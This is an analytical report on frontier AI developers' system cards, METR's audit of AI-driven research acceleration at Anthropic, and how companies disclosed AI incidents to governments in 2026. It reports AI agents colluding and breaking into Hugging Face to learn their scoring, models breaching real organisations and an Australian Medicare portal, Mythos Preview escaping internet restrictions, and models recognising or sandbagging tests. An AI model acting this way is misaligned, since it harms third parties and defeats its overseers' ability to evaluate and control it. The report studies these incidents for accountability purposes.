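Anthropic made a more important change openly. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor said the aim was to avoid a slowdown in development.

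The reasoning behind such a condition is that if one company stops while equally capable rivals continue, dangerous models still arrive at about the same time, and the company that cared enough to stop has less influence over them. A pause by a clear leader, however, gives everyone more time.

The condition becomes a problem if every company adopts it. Only one company can be well ahead of all the others, so at most one would ever have to stop, and in a close race none would. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that frameworks which measure risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards together. They gave their highest score, 34 percent, to Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which is no longer in force.

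Version 3.0 also put more weight on disclosure, through Anthropic's risk reports and a published roadmap for safety work, so outsiders may learn more about dangers that the company has promised to do less to address.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made the newest promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could fill a gap, since SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies it scored a zero for internal audit. How much this helps readers of system cards depends largely on whether the auditors publish their findings or report only to the boards that hired them.

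## How the cards compare with outside tests and real incidents

Readers can use a checklist to confirm that a card contains a result, but someone outside the company has to see the model or the data behind the result to find out whether it is right. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026, when it examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Until then, the public had relied mostly on Anthropic's own claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of that research.

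### The twofold threshold

A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research by replacing the company's researchers and engineers, or by speeding up progress enough that two years' worth takes one. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model was "not close" to replacing its researchers and had not caused a speed-up of that size. The argument since then has been about the speed-up. Speed-ups count only if they come from AI, rather than from extra computing power or a person's clever idea. The rule also applies as soon as Anthropic expects such a speed-up, even if it hasn't observed one yet.

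Anthropic measures progress with an index called AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, using a method from exam marking that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Anthropic then compares how fast scores rose before and after a chosen date. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 after it, progress became 1.9 times as fast.

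*RSP Evaluations*, which summarizes this part of the April card for Mythos Preview, reports that the ratio ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3, depending on the date Anthropic chose for the break. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, which helps explain the large error bars on its score.

Most of that range is above 2, yet Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, mainly because it attributed the gains to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who had made their advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic admitted that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but ordinary readers had to take this evidence on trust.

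### Surveys, code counts and a report in two versions

In the November 2025 card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic staff who used the model heavily reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a comment by Hjalmar Wijk that wunan shared on LessWrong. Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated, but he thought Anthropic had given very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration in the near future.

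METR (2026) made a similar complaint in May about Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It criticised the size and framing of a staff survey, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Code counts are also inconclusive. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. Even if he is right, the company as a whole may gain less, because its researchers still have to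 share computers for their experiments.

In August, Anthropic published another risk report and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

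METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

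Anthropic can fairly say that its public statement matched its best estimate, but it left out its doubt about that estimate. The omission is hard to defend on grounds of secrecy, because readers would learn a lot from the words "we may be above 2" about whether a safety threshold still holds, without rivals learning anything useful.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. This was far more access than METR had for Opus 5.5, which it tested for ten business days.

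METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on AECI since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking the other evidence into account too, it judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been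 unusually slow in the earlier period.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. This share matters because Anthropic's rule concerns acceleration that AI causes. At METR's central estimate, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, which is below the threshold of 2. At the same share, AI alone would reach the threshold if total progress were 2.25 times as fast, which is well within METR's interval.

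Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. If staff feel 12 times as productive at a company progressing twice as fast, the surveys in earlier cards probably deserve little weight too.

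The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

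Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a better argument for redaction than commercial secrecy alone, and it probably holds for training methods. It doesn't obviously hold for every item on the list, and nobody outside the two organisations can judge how far Anthropic went beyond what the argument requires.

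### The card and the share offering

Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes the card's estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic fitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the fits gave an estimate of 2 or more. It also conceded that a lasting change in the rate of progress now explained the scores better than the one-time jump it had previously reported. It still concluded that using the model internally did not double the pace of its research, citing limitations in what the model could do.

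The next day, 10 November, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic declared in the update, as Mowshowitz quotes it, that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes an updated filing more cautiously, saying that the company might soon reach the threshold and had not found that any current model exceeded it.

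| Document | Models covered | Acceleration | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, April | Models up to Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.3 | Not crossed; gains credited to people |
| Public risk report, August | Models of mid-July | Below 2 | Not crossed; METR thinks it plausible that they had |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | Includes unreleased models, up to "Model 4" | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it crossed |
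| Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | Verdict on Mythos 5.2, a variant of "Model 3"; scores also given for an internal model | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Not crossed |
| Updated S-1, 10 November | Expected future models | None given | Met |

The two estimates from November agree almost exactly. Both describe a trend across a series of models, so neither shows how much a particular model contributes. Mowshowitz links METR's figure to Model 4, the newest model the figure covered, and takes the "internal model" in Anthropic's card to be Model 4 too. METR tested an early version of Model 3, which it described as stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research, but was not certain.

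The card and the S-1 don't literally contradict each other. In the card, Anthropic denied that Mythos 5.2 had doubled the pace of research, and in the S-1 it said that it expected future models to help do so. But its policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and the card's verdict addressed only observed acceleration. Anthropic could reply that a card is about one model and that forecasts belong elsewhere. Even so, anyone who read the card on 9 November would have thought the company was still below its threshold, and the correction came in a document written for investors.

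Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold already, whatever it expects. With a threshold of 2 and an interval that runs to 2.28, he argues, the company cannot rule out having passed it. Cotra, writing about her colleagues' findings, reached the same view from METR's report and Anthropic's policy, as Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* records. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

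Whether they are right depends on who bears the burden of proof. The central estimates support Anthropic's position, especially after subtracting the acceleration that AI did not cause. But a company normally wants an early warning before it is sure. Anthropic already takes this cautious approach with CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, and OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra in August, before it had made a final judgement on the Critical level. By that standard, Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed no later than the Mythos 5.2 card, and arguably in August.

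Mowshowitz also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below 2. His evidence, METR's remark that the early version was better at AI research, is thin because final training can change a model's abilities for many reasons. Anthropic had also mentioned safeguards on the development of frontier language models in its June card, so it may not want to give customers its best help with building a rival.

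### A British test of GPT-6 Astra

Outside testers sometimes measure something different from what the developer declared. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, though nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of its runs.

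This fits OpenAI's own rating of Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, but it also shows how the model behaves, which a capability rating doesn't cover. A hospital needs to know both whether a criminal could use the model to attack it and whether the model might attack it while doing some other job for an honest customer. The percentages don't carry over to ordinary use, because the public version has its filters on and the model may not respond to a simulated network as it would to a real one.

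### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A short independent investigation that METR published on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to work in isolation, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them.

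OpenAI had already warned in the GPT-5.6 card that its models could manage parts of an attack, though not a complete one on well-defended targets. The incident doesn't prove that the stated limit was wrong, since hundreds of agents worked together, OpenAI may have been running other models, and Hugging Face may not count as well defended in OpenAI's sense. But someone who relied on the card would have worried about criminals using the model, while the danger came from a test inside OpenAI.

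The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. No rule about what to put in a system card would have shortened the first week of that delay, because OpenAI could not have disclosed something it had not yet noticed.

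Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. On 30 July, three months or more after the earliest evaluations involved, it disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In the meantime, it had published its cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic assessed the overall risk from misalignment as "very low", which it raised to "low" in September because of the incidents.

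It seems more likely that Anthropic did not know about the breaches when it wrote the July card, since companies often find such errors only when they go back through old logs. In that case, the card was an honest account, but Anthropic's monitoring was poor. If Anthropic did know, the omission was serious. The change of label is awkward either way, because evidence already in Anthropic's own records was enough to change its verdict on risk.

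In a letter to Congress, Anthropic first described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked this back, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not why they attacked them.

### When a model recognises the test

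A card can be truthful and still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80 percent of tests. Testers will see harm in 1 percent of their runs. If the next version is just as harmful in real tasks but recognises 96 percent of tests, testers will see harm in 0.2 percent of runs, and the card will appear to show a large improvement.

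The numbers are invented, but the November cards for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra show a worrying trend towards more frequent signs that the models recognise tests. Counting a model's remarks about being tested is a crude measure, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it, or suspect one where there is none. METR had already raised evaluation awareness as a weakness of Anthropic's alignment evidence in its March 2026 review of a report on Opus 4.6, according to an automated summary on PulseAugur.

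Awareness of being tested can also distort capability tests, because a model that expects restrictions if it scores too well has a reason to do badly. Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently knew they were being scored, and this seems to have led them to attack.

Developers can make tests more like real work and can check the results against records of how the model behaves in use. The second option is more reliable but comes late, because a company has to deploy the model, at least internally, before it has any records.

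### Stronger models behind the released one

A card describes the model a company is releasing, which may not be its strongest. METR's report refers to three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic had built over the previous six months. According to The Indian Express, their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic released a variant of Model 3 to the public on 9 November, when its staff already had Model 4.

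The gap changes what outsiders can conclude about the pace of progress. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR arrived at a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and then returned to its old rate. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year, an extra one-time jump of 9 points and a permanent rise to 19 points a year look the same after twelve months. In the second year, the index gains 10 points in the first case and 19 in the second. Anthropic could see the later data needed to distinguish these cases months before anyone else.

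Peter Wildeford, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, adds that companies can run their models with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users can, so they could do far more than the public even with the same model. The figure is rough, but companies surely do have much more computing power available. A card based on tests with a typical amount of computing power may therefore give readers little information about what thousands of copies of the model can do inside the company.

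Anthropic deserves some credit for including an internal model's scores in the Mythos 5.2 card, since a system card doesn't have to include them. But index scores are not a risk assessment, and internal models can do harm even if they are never sold. One was involved in the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July. METR examined only Anthropic, so its report doesn't show how large the gap is at OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

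### What an auditor would need to see

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. It called for audits of the whole company, including models that only its staff use, the security of its systems and how it makes safety decisions. An audit limited to a released model would have missed much of what went wrong in the summer.

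The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best current practice in January and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They wanted the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more confidential material, examine the company's risks more broadly, and rely less on its statements.

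At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, partly because the technical methods don't exist. Companies would therefore have to help develop methods that could expose their own deception, which may be why the proposal asks governments and philanthropists to help fund the research.

The access auditors need depends on the level and subject of the audit. It can include the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company might show some material only to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read directly, although they would then have to trust the summary.

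METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than the first, but its work covered one question instead of the whole company and depended on Anthropic's cooperation throughout. Mowshowitz quotes METR's acknowledgement that two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis for the project, and that in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. The people best placed to explain the figures worked for the company under review, and an auditor with only two or three staff on the job can't easily do without their help.

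Audits also go out of date quickly. METR finished its review on 29 October, and Anthropic released a new model eleven days later. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Under their proposal, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would cover what changes from day to day.

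Under the proposal, auditors would also have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would oversee them, as one does for accountants in the United States. Some METR staff helped write the proposal, so it is not a disinterested account of how much auditing the industry needs. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with companies because it needs their permission for access.

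Brundage and colleagues propose that companies could correct factual errors in an audit and keep sensitive details out of the published version, but should not influence its conclusions. They would also send the unredacted version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, and the public received a redacted version.

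## What happened when companies briefed governments

METR could examine Anthropic's internal data, but officials at a briefing have little beyond the company's own account. Two episodes from 2026 are documented well enough to follow in detail. In the spring, Anthropic warned American officials about Claude Mythos Preview before it announced the model. In September, OpenAI told Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government health portal in June.

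### Mythos Preview, March and April 2026

The public first heard of Mythos on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft blog post about the model in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. Anthropic confirmed that "early access customers" were trying the model and called it a "step change" in performance. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

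It is unclear when those warnings began. On 10 April, Fortune (2026) reported that they had begun at least a month earlier, which would be before the leak. Anthropic said it briefed senior officials before any external release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. But customers already had the model on 26 March, so either the briefings started before then or Anthropic doesn't count early access as a release. The order matters because officials briefed after a leak could already have read some of the information in the news.

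About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft and two security companies. They discussed the security of AI models and how to respond if the models started to give attackers an advantage, according to heise online, which cited anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published its system card. The company gave more than 40 organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. A company official said Anthropic had also been briefing the Commerce Department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and "a broader array of actors", according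 to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. CISA is the civilian agency that helps banks, power plants and other vital services defend their networks.

Apparently on the same day, Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest American banks and urged them to take the model seriously.

The official would not say whether Anthropic had briefed the Pentagon, which the company was suing. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused terms that it feared would let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was briefing the administration anyway because "the government has to know about this stuff". In Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), he argues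 that private companies are building technology that affects national security, so they and the government need new ways to work together. He also promised to brief officials on the next models.

This is a good reason, since a dispute over one department's contract doesn't make a warning about cyberattacks less useful to other departments. It was also convenient for Anthropic, which could still do business with the rest of the government while the case continued.

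Talks about access followed within days. On 17 April, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff would meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Four days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access to the model, although some other agencies were using it.

### What the briefing changed

The limited release would probably have happened without any briefing. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. He said the feedback from testing it internally and with a very small group was "overwhelmingly clear". He did not mention officials' views as a reason.

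The meeting with the banks is more likely to have been influenced by a briefing. If Bessent and Powell held it on launch day, they are very unlikely to have been reacting to the system card. They could have been reacting to the leak, which was 12 days old by then, but they would have learned more from a briefing about the model and when it was coming. My best guess is that the briefing made the meeting earlier and better informed, though nobody has published evidence of how the meeting came about.

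The public announcement of Mythos would have been enough to make officials ask to use it, even without a briefing. The Treasury looks after the financial system and the Department of Energy looks after the electric grid, and both could use the model to look for weak points before an attacker did. One administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's tools (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*).

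CISA's experience shows that a briefing can be of little use without access to the model. Anthropic had told the agency about the risks, but two weeks after the launch its staff could not run the model. Defenders who know only that a model can find flaws in every major operating system have reason to hurry, but they don't know which flaws to fix.

The system card reached people who received no briefing. It described how Mythos Preview had broken out of restricted internet access during a test and posted details of its method on obscure public websites. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* brought this episode to a much wider audience. But public information can also arrive second-hand. On 28 April, when the card had been free to read for three weeks, California's emergency services office issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), that drew part of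 its description of the model from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner.

Nobody has published what officials heard in private, so we can't tell how much it added to the card. Anthropic said the briefings covered the model's full capabilities, for attack and defence. Its public *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that the company made errors in training, monitoring, evaluating and securing the model, information officials might have found just as useful. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks at this level of capability, but it wrote that its standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It blacked out parts of the report and promised the full text to internal reviewers and "some external reviewers", without specifying whether any worked for a government.

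The administration's policy changed that spring, but not consistently. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that one set of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models while another was trying to give more agencies access to them. It also described the government as moving towards a system in which companies submit models for review before a wide release. The briefings may have contributed to these changes, but so may the leak, the system card and the prospect of similar models from other companies. Later decisions, such as the executive order of June 2026, are even harder to trace to what officials heard in March or April.

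Anthropic briefed governments but still decided who could use the model. Some security experts thought the world would be safer if every defender had it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that he was most struck by how much everyone relied on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

### Warning or publicity?

Some officials were suspicious of Anthropic's motives. One told Axios that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, but accused the company of "fear tactics". The official thought Anthropic was using Mythos to find allies in the government during its fight with the Pentagon, and succeeding.

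According to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder*, Clark said at a conference in April that Mythos was "not a special model", that other companies would soon have equally capable ones, and that Chinese models anyone could download would catch up within a year and a half. A company that only wanted to promote its product would have little reason to say this. But the remarks could still help promote it, because being first with something everyone will soon need is good advertising, and a warning that rivals are close behind makes the government's need for help more urgent.

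The test results are better evidence because outsiders can check them. Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and its maintainers can tell whether the flaw is real. At launch, however, outsiders could check only a small part of the evidence, because 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were unpatched and Anthropic could not safely publish them.

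By 14 May, Paul Lyons, a senior Defense Department official, was calling Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us", MeriTalk reported. His department had good reason to dismiss exaggerated claims from a company that was suing it. The company's warning was probably both sincere and good for its business.

### A notice sent to a public mailbox

The Australian case began in June 2026 with a research task given to an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating. OpenAI never meant to release the model, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions.

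The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public interface, without an account or password. This happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia.

According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for the first 54 of those days, and it did not tell the people affected during the 30 days after it found out.

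Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next two weeks from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI's security team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the agency informed Australia's cyber intelligence service the same day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office found out nine days after the email arrived. He announced the breach on 24 September, after some worry among government staff that OpenAI would go public first.

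The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay. An agency that invites reports of security flaws should read them within hours, whoever sends them. But OpenAI had much better ways to get the government's attention. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach about three weeks before that meeting. Altman may not have known about the breach, in which case the company had failed to brief him before he met a government it had wronged.

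The notice was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. It later said, in an account that IT-Online reproduces, that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, though no individual patient records. Defenders need to know about stolen credentials at once so they can replace them. OpenAI attributed the 30-day gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but the notice still got an important fact wrong.

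Officials then passed incomplete information on to the public. On the day of the announcement, Marles described the agents' dealings with three other government websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Within days, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system in Victoria and that a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales had returned internal logs and configuration data. It was unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible. The episode was minor by the standards of ordinary hacking, but officials depended on OpenAI for the facts they needed to judge its severity.

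OpenAI apologised on 28 September 2026 in a post titled *How we will do better for Australia*. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the response "was not good enough". He said staff had wanted more facts before speaking to anyone and had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical people. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

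Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify victims even when it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had started monitoring its training runs in real time, and that when an agent hacked another system in New South Wales, OpenAI alerted the state government within 48 hours. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then, so the quick notice gives the promise some support but doesn't show what the company will do without that scrutiny.

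### What the law required

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was voluntary, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters. Kwon said OpenAI had tried to invent a standard for its own "voluntary actions". Both companies said they would welcome a mandatory standard.

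Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but HeadTopics reports that the agent violated no current law when it broke in. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Australia has a compulsory scheme for reporting data breaches, but it covers personal information, and there is no sign that the agent took any. A legal duty to report also evidently doesn't guarantee speed. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that 117 of the 165 breaches Services Australia reported under the scheme between 2018–19 and 2024–25 reached the regulator at least 50 days after the agency became aware of them. OpenAI, which had no such duty, took 30 days.

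Foreign laws were of little help to Australia. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but it is aimed at deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Fortune (2026) overlooked this law when it reported on 7 September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents like this one. According to Fortune, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. It is doubtful that either law covered an unreleased model reading Australian medicine statistics, and even if one did, the report would have gone to California or the EU rather than to Australia.

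On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the incident. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendations are for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders can't check what the government learned about its own delays.

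### Congress and the Security Council

Members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI about other incidents before Australia knew about the Medicare breach. Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company on 10 August, the day before it discovered the breach, and received an answer on 31 August. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. According to Fortune, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had asked whether the company knew of any similar cases and that it had refused to answer.

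If Ryan is right, legislators asked the right question and learned nothing from OpenAI's reply, although the company's security team had known about the Medicare breach for almost three weeks. OpenAI might have had a decent reason to tell the victim before Congress, but it had told neither. A letter from individual members of Congress also has no legal force.

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported that month. Members with no institute for testing AI could hear directly from the companies' leaders. Albanese, who was also in New York, used a UN speech to describe how an AI agent had hacked his country's health insurance system, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

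### Who controlled the disclosure

| | Mythos Preview | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What a model could do | What an agent had done |
| Timing | Anthropic chose it, but a leak intervened | OpenAI chose it, 30 days after discovery |
| Content | Anthropic chose it; unpublished | OpenAI chose it; later corrected on credentials |
| Recipients | CISA, Commerce and other officials | A public mailbox at one agency |
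| First public account | A press report of the leak | The prime minister, 14 days after the notice |

In both cases the company decided when to speak, what to reveal and whom to tell. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic used that freedom much better. It went to senior people early and offered to come back, whereas OpenAI sent an email to an inbox nobody was watching closely.

Anthropic also took months to disclose break-ins by its own models, so it would be unfair to conclude that it is simply the more candid company. The two kinds of news also have very different consequences for a company. It may win customers by telling officials that its model is extraordinarily good at finding security flaws, but it may face an investigation if it tells them that its agent has broken into their server. Companies can therefore be expected to share the first kind of news sooner, whatever their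 principles.

Two cases can't establish how often this happens or what officials would have done without a briefing. In the Mythos case, for example, there is no way to observe how Washington would have responded to press reports alone. The evidence is also uneven. Much of what is known about the Mythos briefings comes from Anthropic and from anonymous officials, several of whom had a stake in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Medicare case is documented in dated emails, but only because an Australian senator asked for them.

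We hear about an incident only if someone discloses or discovers it, so cases in which a company told nobody are missing. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. Without naming the victims, OpenAI could publish the dates on which it discovered each incident and sent each notice, which would show whether Medicare was typical.

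## What the US government did with the information

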